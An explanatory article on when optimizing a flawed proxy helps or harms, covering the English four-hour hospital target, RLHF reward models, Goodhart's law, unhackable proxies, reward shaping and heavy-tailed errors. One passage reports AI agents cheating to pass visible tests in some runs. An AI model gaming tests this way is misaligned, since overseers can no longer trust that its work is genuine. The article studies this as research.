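# When optimizing a flawed proxy works as well as optimizing the true objective

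## What it means for a flawed measure to help

People who want something that is hard to measure usually settle for a number that is easier to get. Schools raise test scores in the hope of raising learning, and developers train an AI system to earn a high automatic grade in the hope that people will find it useful. The true objective is what the designer or user wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is the number used in its place. An optimizer is anything that searches for higher proxy scores, such as a training algorithm, a manager with a target to meet, or a rule like "take the top-scoring item". Optimization pressure is how far that search moves behavior toward high scores. The reference policy is the behavior from which the search starts, and it matters because people's trust in the proxy is based on that behavior.

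In some documented cases, optimizing a flawed proxy worked at least as well as optimizing the true objective would have, though much of the practice's bad reputation is deserved. Judging such cases requires care about what "worked" means, as an example from outside computing shows.

### A waiting-time target in English hospitals

In 2004 England began requiring emergency departments to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of patients (later 95 percent) within four hours of arrival. The true objective is presumably patients' health, and the proxy is the share of patients who leave the department within four hours. Managers and staff optimize this proxy, since a manager could lose their job over a poor record.

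The proxy is flawed because a patient who leaves after 3 hours and 59 minutes is no healthier for it than one who leaves after 4 hours and 1 minute. Staff responded to the flaw by working to the deadline. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), which draws on records of 15 million visits, a visit was 2.5 times more likely to end in the ten minutes before the deadline than in any other ten-minute window. Inpatient admissions rose by 12 percent, and some of those patients were probably admitted only to meet the deadline.

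*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) estimated that the target still cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes, their 30-day mortality by 14 percent and their one-year mortality by about 3 percent. Because the target covered the whole country, there were no untreated hospitals to compare. The economists used the shape of the spike to infer what waits would have been without a deadline, then separated changes in treatment from changes in which patients staff saw first. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but the pattern across diagnoses supports it. Fewer deaths were associated with shorter waits, not with more admissions. IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) reports that the gains were largest for sepsis and stroke, which are time-critical, and absent for several cancers that are not.

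So the target distorted decisions but also saved lives, because for the sickest patients the easiest way to raise the proxy was also good medicine. That is not guaranteed to continue. HSJ's *Chase ‘quick wins’ to hit A&E target, hospitals told* reported advice urging hospitals to concentrate on children, less sick patients and "near miss breaches" in the last weeks of the financial year. Treating those patients faster improves the percentage, but they have the least to gain from speed. Hospitals have not met the target since 2013-14. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* found in September 2026 that the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more had tripled since before the pandemic.

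### How AI systems optimize a proxy

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is its reply, and an external scorer supplies the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this setup "somewhat contrived".

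Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, so developers show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model's score then serves as the reward. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI treats the reward model's prediction as the proxy and questions such as "How helpful is this response?" as the true objective. It acknowledges that human preferences can also miss what people really care about. Other rewards don't use human judges. A gold reward represents the true objective in an experiment, for instance by checking a reply against the known answer to a math problem. A majority-vote reward goes to replies that agree with the most frequent answer among the model's own samples, and a random reward depends only on chance.

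The usual way to train on any of these is policy gradient. The model writes several replies to one prompt, the scorer gives reply *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, and the algorithm subtracts the average *r̄*. It then changes the model's parameters in the direction

Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*),

where π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability of reply *y*ᵢ to prompt *x*. Replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less so. Because of the subtraction, adding ten points to every reward changes nothing. And a reply that the model never writes has no part in the sum, however absurd a score the reward model would have given it. A badly wrong reward can therefore do little damage if its errors concern things the model does not do.

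Developers commonly restrain the training by penalizing distance from the reference policy, here the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure that distance by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use a standard result for the policy that best trades reward against this penalty:

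π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

Here π₀ is the reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, the trained model stays close to π₀, its starting point. As β shrinks, optimization pressure grows, and nearly all the probability moves to the replies with the highest proxy scores among those π₀ could produce at all.

Social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, which is a proxy for the feed's true objective. For each post, the platform predicts how likely the user is to click, like, share or reply, and how long they will stay. It adds up these predictions, using weights its engineers chose, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. People disagree about what the true objective should be.

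### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern observed in past data tends to break down once somebody leans on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's law now refers more broadly to the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

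- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for the error in them, so the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests.
- Extremal: selection reaches extreme cases, where the relationship that held in ordinary ones no longer does.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal, like a teacher who raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the measure, as in the story of colonial India, where people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

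None of the four implies that the true objective must fall. In the simple regressional model, where the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score still raises the expected value of the goal, though by less than the score suggests. The hospital target lost some of its value as a measure, because a wait of 3 hours and 55 minutes came to reflect the deadline more than the patient, but what it was meant to measure still improved. Discussions of Goodhart's law often fail to distinguish a measure becoming less informative from the objective getting worse.

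In reward hacking, a policy scores high on the proxy reward but does badly on the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a reference policy. Hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. Training on average speed breaks the correlation and leaves commutes worse than before.

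Current AI agents sometimes hack rewards. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's submission, 33% of the agents cheated. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. The same kind of proxy leads to cheating in some runs and not in others, which suggests that the proxy alone does not determine the outcome.

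### Four claims that sound alike

"The proxy helped" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison it requires |
| --- | --- |
| It beat doing nothing | The true value reached by optimizing the proxy, against the true value of the reference policy |
| It matched direct optimization | The same optimizer, starting point and budget, run once on the proxy and once on the true objective |
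| It beat direct optimization | The same pair of runs, repeated until the gap clearly exceeds the variation between runs |
| It beat a rival measure called "aligned" | Both results, judged by a yardstick that neither side optimized |

The hospital study supports only the claim in the top row. It compared outcomes under the deadline with an estimate of what they would have been without it. No hospitals were run on a target for survival itself, and the IFS researchers allow that some other incentive might do as well or better. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking means failing to beat the reference policy on the true objective, so evidence for this modest claim shows only that the proxy was not hacked.

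Showing that a proxy matches or beats direct optimization is harder, because someone has to be able to optimize the true objective for comparison. This is why so much of the evidence comes from experiments with a gold reward. By definition, no policy does better on the true objective than the best policy for it. But real optimizers have limited time, noisy data and a particular starting point, and often stop far short of that policy, so optimizing a proxy can still produce a better result than an actual run of direct optimization.

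The last row covers disputes in which one side's measure sounds more like the true objective. Suppose a platform switches from optimizing engagement to optimizing users' answers to a survey question, and users end up less satisfied by some third standard. Optimizing engagement then worked better than optimizing the survey answers, which are also a proxy. This comparison doesn't show whether it would have worked better than optimizing users' real interests.

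### Agreement at the top

An example with three options (A, B and C) and two proxies (P and Q) shows what makes a proxy succeed in the stronger senses.

| Option | True value | Score under P | Score under Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6.2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| D | −5 | 9 | – |

Among A, B and C, choosing the highest score under P gives A, the best option, just as direct optimization would. Choosing by Q gives B, worth 6, only slightly more than the 5.7 average from picking at random. P leads to the better choice even though its correlation with the true values is only about 0.44, against about 0.88 for Q. P's error is to rank the poor option C above the decent option B, which doesn't affect which option comes first. Q's only error is smaller, but it puts B ahead of A.

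For a very small step away from random choice, the gain in true value is proportional to the correlation, so Q does better. Correlation stops mattering as optimization pressure rises and the choice narrows to the top scorer.

Once D is added, choosing by P gives −5, the worst result available, even though P's scores for the other options haven't changed. A designer who weighted all four options equally would notice, since P's correlation drops to about −0.60. But options like D tend to be rare in ordinary behavior. If the reference policy produces D once in a hundred tries and the other three equally often, P's correlation is still about 0.30, and P would qualify as a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. An optimizer could then draw *n* options from this policy and keep the one with the highest P score, a method called best-of-*n*. On average, the option it keeps is worth 5.6 with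 one draw and 8.5 with eight, but only 0.5 with a hundred, because a hundred draws include D more often than not.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with a language model. Two ordinary replies have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward ranks them correctly. The model writes a third reply 2% of the time. This reply has a true acceptability of 0.4 but gets the highest reward, 0.64 compared with 0.62 for the better ordinary reply, because it triggers a spurious component of the reward.

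Zhang and colleagues worked out the same point for a continuous range of replies. When their hypothetical reward model reversed the order of the best replies, results looked acceptable under light training and collapsed under heavier training. When it ranked only the top 10% correctly and misgraded everything else, the trained model still came close to the best achievable result under moderate optimization pressure. Their calculation assumes that the proxy scores have the same distribution as the true ones, so if the best tenth of replies have the top scores, no bad reply can also have one. Option D breaks that assumption. To agree with the true objective at the top, a proxy must therefore give the best available options high scores and give nothing bad within the optimizer's reach a higher one. A proxy that ranked every option correctly would meet both conditions, but P also met them over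 A, B and C, even though its ranking was worse than Q's.

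## When the proxy and the true objective rank the options alike

If a proxy ranks every option in the same order as the true objective, no amount of optimization pressure can do harm. Whether the rankings agree depends on the available options as well as on the proxy and the true objective. In the earlier example, adding option D changed the proxy's top-ranked option from the best to the worst.

### Unhackable proxies

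Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this idea a precise form. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

*J*_proxy(π) > *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) < *J*_true(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true value. The proxy may score two policies the same when their true values differ, and vice versa. A reward that gives every policy the same score is therefore unhackable but useless, and Skalse and colleagues call it trivial. They call two rewards equivalent if both rewards order all the policies identically, including ties.

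"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. Any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms and at most leaves out the kitchen, so it is never worth less to the owner. A proxy can also safely ignore some differences in importance. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding each equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, rewarding each equally is hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth only 2.5.

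This assumes that the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also act at random, one possible policy is to clean the attic nine days in ten and do nothing else. Under the proxy that rewards two rooms, this policy scores 0.9 and cleaning only the kitchen scores 0. But their true values are 0.9 and 1, so the proxy is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may randomize, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable are equivalent. The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum,

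*J*(π) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) · *F*(*s*, *a*),

where *F*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less. Each reward thus picks out one direction of improvement in the space of these visit counts. If two rewards pick out different directions, some small change in behavior raises one and lowers the other. Randomizing policies can always make that small change. Keeping only policies close to the best one doesn't help, and neither does keeping only those that rarely randomize, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

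Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so the reward at the first tie serves as the proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in this proof. If the policies' visit counts all lie on one line, as they must when there are only two policies, all the policies tie at once and the proxy is trivial. The result holds once this case is excluded.

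The theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, so a designer's own proxy may still be hackable. But a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. In the earlier example, proxy P was hackable over A, B and C because it scored C above B, yet maximizing it gave the best option. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements about policies that training would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it matters little that the proxy would undervalue one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that in policy-gradient training, errors can be harmless or even useful when they reorder policies, and can slow learning even when they preserve the order.

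A small mismatch doesn't guarantee safety either, because according to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a proxy can be catastrophic at any level of misspecification, however small. But the proof uses a contrived proxy that matches human values everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst possible states. The theorem is about the worst proxy that fits the evidence, which designers seldom have reason to build.

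### Fewer options, fewer disagreements

Unhackability is a condition on every pair of policies. Removing policies creates no new pairs, so it can make a proxy safer but never less safe. Suppose the robot that earns reward only for the attic has enough battery to clean just one room. Every room is worth 1, so no available plan with a higher proxy score has a lower true value. The proxy is as crude as before, but the robot can no longer clean both other rooms, which was the plan that made the proxy hackable. The drawback is that it can no longer clean the whole house either.

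*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee that covers only two policies, the reference policy and the one that results from optimizing a repaired proxy. The proxy therefore only has to rank these two correctly. This is enough to show that the optimized policy is no worse than the reference policy under the true objective, but it doesn't guarantee anything about other policies.

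An agent's lack of skill also limits its options. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that a humanoid robot acting at random will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless, while a highly capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fully capable agent is safe only if its proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about the true objective. The designer can't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, so the proxy has to be right about an enormous number of them. The basic theorem makes the unrealistic assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets groups of similar outcomes share a value, but the amount of information required can remain just as large.

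They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy makes a sufficiently constrained agent better than the baseline. The constraint in their proof is severe: the agent may choose only among policies that already looked best to someone who knew nothing about the environment, and the proxy changes only how likely it is to choose each one. The practical counterparts of this constraint are penalties for moving away from a base policy and stopping training early.

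### Rewards that differ at every step but agree in total

Over stochastic policies, the only useful unhackable rewards are those equivalent to the true reward, though they can look quite different from it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of equivalent rewards while studying reward shaping, which adds bonuses along the way to help a program learn.

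Careless bonuses can teach a system the wrong behavior. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a simulated bicycle to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles (quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides on the paper).

The remedy is to give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and to make the bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ equal to

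*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the task ends at *s*₃, the designer sets the potential there to zero. If the task goes on forever, the last term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the learner starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount.

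In one example, γ = 0.9 and a path passes through states with potentials 2, 5, 8 and 0, with a reward of 10 on the last step.

| Step | Original reward | Bonus | New reward | Discount | Discounted bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | 2 | 0.81 | −6.48 |

The discounted bonuses sum to −2, the negative of the starting potential, so the path's total falls from 8.1 to 6.1. A worse path from the same start passes through states with potentials 6 and 1 and ends with a reward of 4. Its bonuses are 3.4, −5.1 and −1, which also sum to −2 after discounting, so its total falls from 3.24 to 1.24. The better path leads by 4.86 under either reward, even though the two rewards look very different step by step.

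The potential must be zero at the end. If the final state in the table had a potential of 10, the first route's total would be 7.29 higher, and a route ending in a state with a different potential would have its total changed by a different amount. The total would then depend on the policy, and the best policy could change.

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best (Müller and Kudenko, 2025). For the bicycle, a potential that rises toward the goal would reward approaching and penalize retreating, so the bonuses around a full circle would sum to zero, ignoring discounting. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any transition bonus without this form, there is some environment in which the best policy with the bonus is suboptimal under the true reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses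 that this holds only without further assumptions about the environment. Another kind of bonus may therefore do no harm in a particular task.

This theorem is about totals, so it holds however strange the potentials are, but it doesn't cover how quickly a program will learn. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the bonuses have the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is, which may speed up learning. Shaping can't repair a flawed original reward, because that reward is still in the sum. If the original reward omits something people care about, the shaped reward omits it too.

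### When the proxy leaves something out

Most proxies leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and because resources are limited, only some combinations are feasible. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and an optimizer raises the proxy as far as it can.

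Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest level. If any of an omitted attribute were left, the optimizer could give some up and spend the freed resources on one that counts. The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss:

- Moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or bad. Formally, for every level *u*, the set of states that are affordable and worth at least *u* is compact, which means closed and bounded.
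- Some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

When both conditions hold, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Diminishing returns are the typical way to meet the first condition. It holds, for instance, if the value gained from another unit of resource falls toward zero as an attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to both value and resource use, and each additional unit of an attribute requires at least some minimum amount of resource.

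Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can go below zero, the best feed has 5 of each, for a true value of 20. Maximizing only the sum of revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a true value of 14.1.

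The first theorem assumes that giving up some of one attribute always frees resources for another. Suppose a tutor has ten hours a week, and each hour adds one unit to a pupil's reading or arithmetic. The true value is √reading + √arithmetic, but the only test is in reading. The tutor starts with three hours on each, for a value of 3.46. Spending the four spare hours on reading raises the value to 4.38, close to the best possible 4.47. After that, the tutor can raise the test score only by taking hours from arithmetic. With all ten hours on reading, the value is 3.16, lower than at the start.

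If the tutor's second subject is vocabulary instead of arithmetic, and each hour of reading practice adds one unit of reading and half a unit of vocabulary, then cutting vocabulary frees no time. Ten hours of practice give the highest test score, the most vocabulary, and the highest true value available, √10 + √5 ≈ 5.40. The test omits half of what matters in both cases, but time spent on arithmetic is taken from reading, whereas reading practice also builds vocabulary. The English waiting-time target worked like the vocabulary case for patients with sepsis, but once managers favor patients who are quick to discharge, better figures come with worse health for the sickest patients.

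A proxy that ignores one feature can still lead to the best outcome when features compete. Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a case where features *x* and *y* share a budget, *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the true value is *x* + 2*y*. A proxy that counts only *y* works here because each unit of *y* is worth twice the *x* it displaces.

Neth is mostly pessimistic about proxies but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why they fail. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. Suppose the true value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and the constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. Compactness holds here, and maximizing the proxy leads to a true value of about 4.25. That is a loss from a starting point of (3, 3), where the value is 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where it is 4.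 Compactness is also too strong because it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. Rescaling *x* + *y* to lie between 0 and 1 gives it a lower limit without changing the order of the states, so the proxy fails just as before.

Neth prefers two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level.
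- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lowest level now, and every feasible state in which it is at its lowest level is worse than the present one.

Given the theorem that omitted features go to their lowest levels, Minimal Balance implies that maximizing the proxy falls short of the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that it ends up worse than doing nothing. In the example that starts at (2, 2), Minimal Balance holds and Actual Balance fails, so the proxy beats the starting point but falls about 2.39 short of the 6.64 that direct optimization would have reached. Neth calls this shortfall the ideal proxy loss. If the effort of finding and maximizing the true objective outweighs this loss, the proxy is the better choice.

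Actual Balance is plausible for many real proxies. In Neth's example, a university department maximizes its number of publications. If its papers currently have some significance, no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance. But both arguments still rely on the theorem about omitted features, so they apply only when the features compete. In the reading and vocabulary example, Actual Balance holds because a pupil with no vocabulary would be worse off than at present. Maximizing the reading score still does no harm, since it never pushes vocabulary down. The results also describe only the end state of optimization, so they don't show how soon the harm begins, and Neth accepts that a proxy may improve matters in the short run.

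Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the optimizer must leave the attributes the proxy omits unchanged. Optimizing a suitable proxy then gains exactly as much as optimizing the true objective. This constraint is another case of removing options. They also consider updating the proxy as circumstances change, so that it always covers the attributes that matter most. Neth objects that both remedies require people to track the things they used a proxy to avoid measuring.

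### Maximizing a best guess

So far the true objective has been fixed, even if nobody could measure it. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Stuart Armstrong asked what to do when nobody knows which of several objectives is the true one. In his example, a robot can stand on a left, middle or right square and moves at most one square per turn. There is a 50.1% chance that each turn on the left square is worth 1, and a 49.9% chance that each turn on the right square is worth 1 instead. The robot can't find out which.

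The best policy is to go left and stay there. This earns 0.501 per turn on average, compared with 0.499 on the right, and alternating wastes turns in the middle. The proxy agrees with the *expected* true objective about which policy is best, even though it may disagree completely with the true objective itself. This looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law, since the robot pursues one candidate objective and ignores another that is almost as likely. But someone who cared only about the right square, and didn't know in advance which square would turn out to be likelier, would accept the rule "maximize the likelier one", because it gives them an even chance of getting everything they want, and going back and forth would give them less on average.

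The argument depends on linear returns, meaning that the thousandth turn on a square is worth as much as the first. Armstrong then lets the value of another turn fall to 1/(log *n* + 1) after *n* turns on the same square. With natural logarithms, after 100 turns on the left, another is worth about 0.18, or 0.09 once multiplied by the probability that the left square counts. A first turn on the right still has an expected value of about 0.5. The best policy is now to keep returning to both squares, however unequal the probabilities. Armstrong suggests that extreme outcomes alarm people because a world with twice the friendship and no fun is similarly not as good as one with both.

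Compromises can also change the answer. If the robot can reach a square worth 0.7 under the left objective and 0.5 under the right one, the square's expected value is 0.60, so the robot should go there instead. If another square is worth 1.5 under the left objective and −0.1 under the right one, its expected value is 0.70, and the best policy scores slightly lower under the right objective than doing nothing would.

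Armstrong adds that the robot should weight all the candidate objectives by probability, and that their scales must be comparable, or the robot will pursue whichever objective is easiest to score on. The true objective must also be among the candidates and must not be penalized for being complicated. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to meet, because learning methods tend to favor simple explanations and human values are probably not simple.

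In the comments, a reader named Flo doubted that anyone could predict how quickly returns diminish, and worried that limited resources would set the candidate objectives against each other. Armstrong replied that resource limits still leave room for mutual gain, as they do in most of the economy, and that the serious problem is objectives that directly oppose each other. Armstrong had also explained the bad cases as "negative-sum", but corrected the post after a commenter pointed out that the total across both objectives was higher in the bad example than in the good one. The commenter proposed looking instead at the best trade-offs available between the two objectives. If they form a curve that bulges outward, a compromise is best unless one objective is much more probable. If they form a straight line, as with the two squares, even a tiny difference in probability sends the robot to one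 end.

Rohin Shah objected that the robot has no way to learn. Shah wrote that when an agent can gather information about the true objective, maximizing the most likely candidate, or the average of the candidates, is almost always worse. Armstrong agreed. In the original example, a robot that could ask which square counts would earn 1 per turn afterward instead of 0.501, so asking would be worth a long delay.

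## How hard a proxy can be pushed before it stops helping

Few real proxies rank every option the way the true objective does, so nearly all of them are hackable in the strict sense. Many still help up to a point, and some keep helping however hard they are optimized. How hard a proxy can be optimized before it stops helping depends mostly on how large its largest errors are and whether they favor good options or bad ones.

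### True value plus error

Let *G* be the true value of an outcome, and write its proxy score as

*M* = *G* + error.

Optimization then means keeping only the outcomes that score above a threshold *m*, and raising *m* increases the optimization pressure. Best-of-*n* works roughly like this. Training fits this description less well because it changes which outcomes a system produces.

The simplest case is the one where *G* and the error are jointly normal with an average of zero. Let *a* be the variance of *G*, *b* the variance of the error, and *c* their covariance, which is positive if better outcomes tend to get more generous errors and negative if they tend to get harsher ones. For jointly normal quantities, the expected value of *G* at a given score is a straight-line function of *M*, with a slope equal to the covariance of *G* and *M* divided by the variance of *M*. The covariance is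 *a* + *c* and the variance is *a* + *b* + 2*c*, so

E[*G* | *M*] = (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) · *M*.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Expected true value per point of score | Correlation of *G* and *M* | Average true value of the top 1% by score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.87 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.35 | −0.9 |

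With independent errors (*c* = 0), an outcome that scores 10 is worth 8 on average. With *c* = −1, the errors shrink the differences between outcomes by just enough to make the score right on average. With *c* = +1, they exaggerate the differences, so an outcome that scores 10 is worth only 7.1 on average. But the top 1% by score has the highest average true value in this case, because the exaggeration makes good outcomes easier to pick out. Choosing the top 1% by true value would yield an average of 5.3 when *a* = 4. In this model, the share of that gain obtained by choosing with the proxy equals the proxy's correlation with true value, so a correlation of 0.94 gives 94% of the gain, however selective the choice.

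In the bottom row, each extra unit of true value lowers the error by 1.5 on average, so the score falls by half a point. A grader who likes accuracy but dislikes the accompanying caveats even more might give scores like these. Selecting for high scores then makes outcomes worse, even though normal distributions have thin tails and huge errors are very rare. But the score is negatively correlated with true value even before selection, so it isn't a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and a check of ordinary outcomes would reveal the problem.

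The slope is also the same at every threshold, so a proxy that helps under light optimization pressure helps under any pressure, as long as the model holds. If a proxy helps under light pressure but does harm under heavier pressure, *G* and its error can't be jointly normal.

### Four outcomes of selecting harder

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four things that can happen as the threshold rises:

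- No Goodhart: among the selected outcomes, score and true value stay positively correlated, and the expected true value approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but the expected true value still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the expected true value stays below some level short of the maximum.
- Strong: the expected true value approaches its minimum.

They proved that the jointly normal model gives the benign outcome whenever *G* has a larger variance than the error, regardless of their covariance. The harmful case in the table doesn't meet this condition, because its error has the larger variance.

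A score can lose its correlation with the true value and still lead to better results. Very high scores are rare, so the outcomes that pass a high threshold mostly score just above it, and the spread of their scores shrinks roughly as 1/*m*. Outcomes with identical scores still differ in true value as much as before, so the remaining differences in score explain less of the differences in true value, and the correlation also falls roughly as 1/*m*. But the group's average true value keeps rising as the threshold rises.

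With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the correlation is 0.89 among all outcomes, 0.53 among the top 1% and 0.35 among the top millionth. The average true value over the same groups rises from 0 to 4.8 to 8.9. The low correlation among the top millionth could make the score look like a poor guide, even though selecting outcomes by that score worked very well.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from an unusually large error than from a very good outcome.

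Suppose that true values lie evenly between 0 and 1, that the error is independent of them, and that an outcome scores at least 100. A worthless outcome needs an error of 100 to get there, and the best possible outcome needs an error of 99. What the score reveals about true value therefore depends on how much likelier an error above 99 is than one above 100:

- If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, it is about 10⁴³ times likelier. Nearly every outcome that passes has a true value close to 1.
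- If the error is exponential with a mean of 1, it is 2.7 times likelier, and the ratio is the same at every higher threshold. The average true value levels off at 0.58.
- If the error follows a power law, with a chance of exceeding *x* that falls as *x*^−2.5, it is only 2.5% likelier. The score now reveals almost nothing, and the average true value sinks back toward 0.5, where it would have been without any selection.

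In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyzed the exponential and power-law cases. Under power-law errors, as selection gets stricter, the expected true value first rises, because ordinary errors are small, and then drops sharply. They estimate that the drop starts once the selected share falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be unwise to select less than the top half. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

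This rule assumes that true values have an upper limit. If true values also follow a power law, a high score may well reflect a very good outcome. When their tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation between score and true value among top scorers approaches 1. When it is lighter, selecting harder still eventually does harm, but the harm can take very strong selection to appear. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, it began only when selecting about one in four million.

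Penalizing KL divergence from the reference policy, the usual safeguard in language-model training, doesn't solve the problem. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small divergence. When the heavy tail comes from the error and true value is light-tailed, such policies may achieve no more true value than the reference policy.

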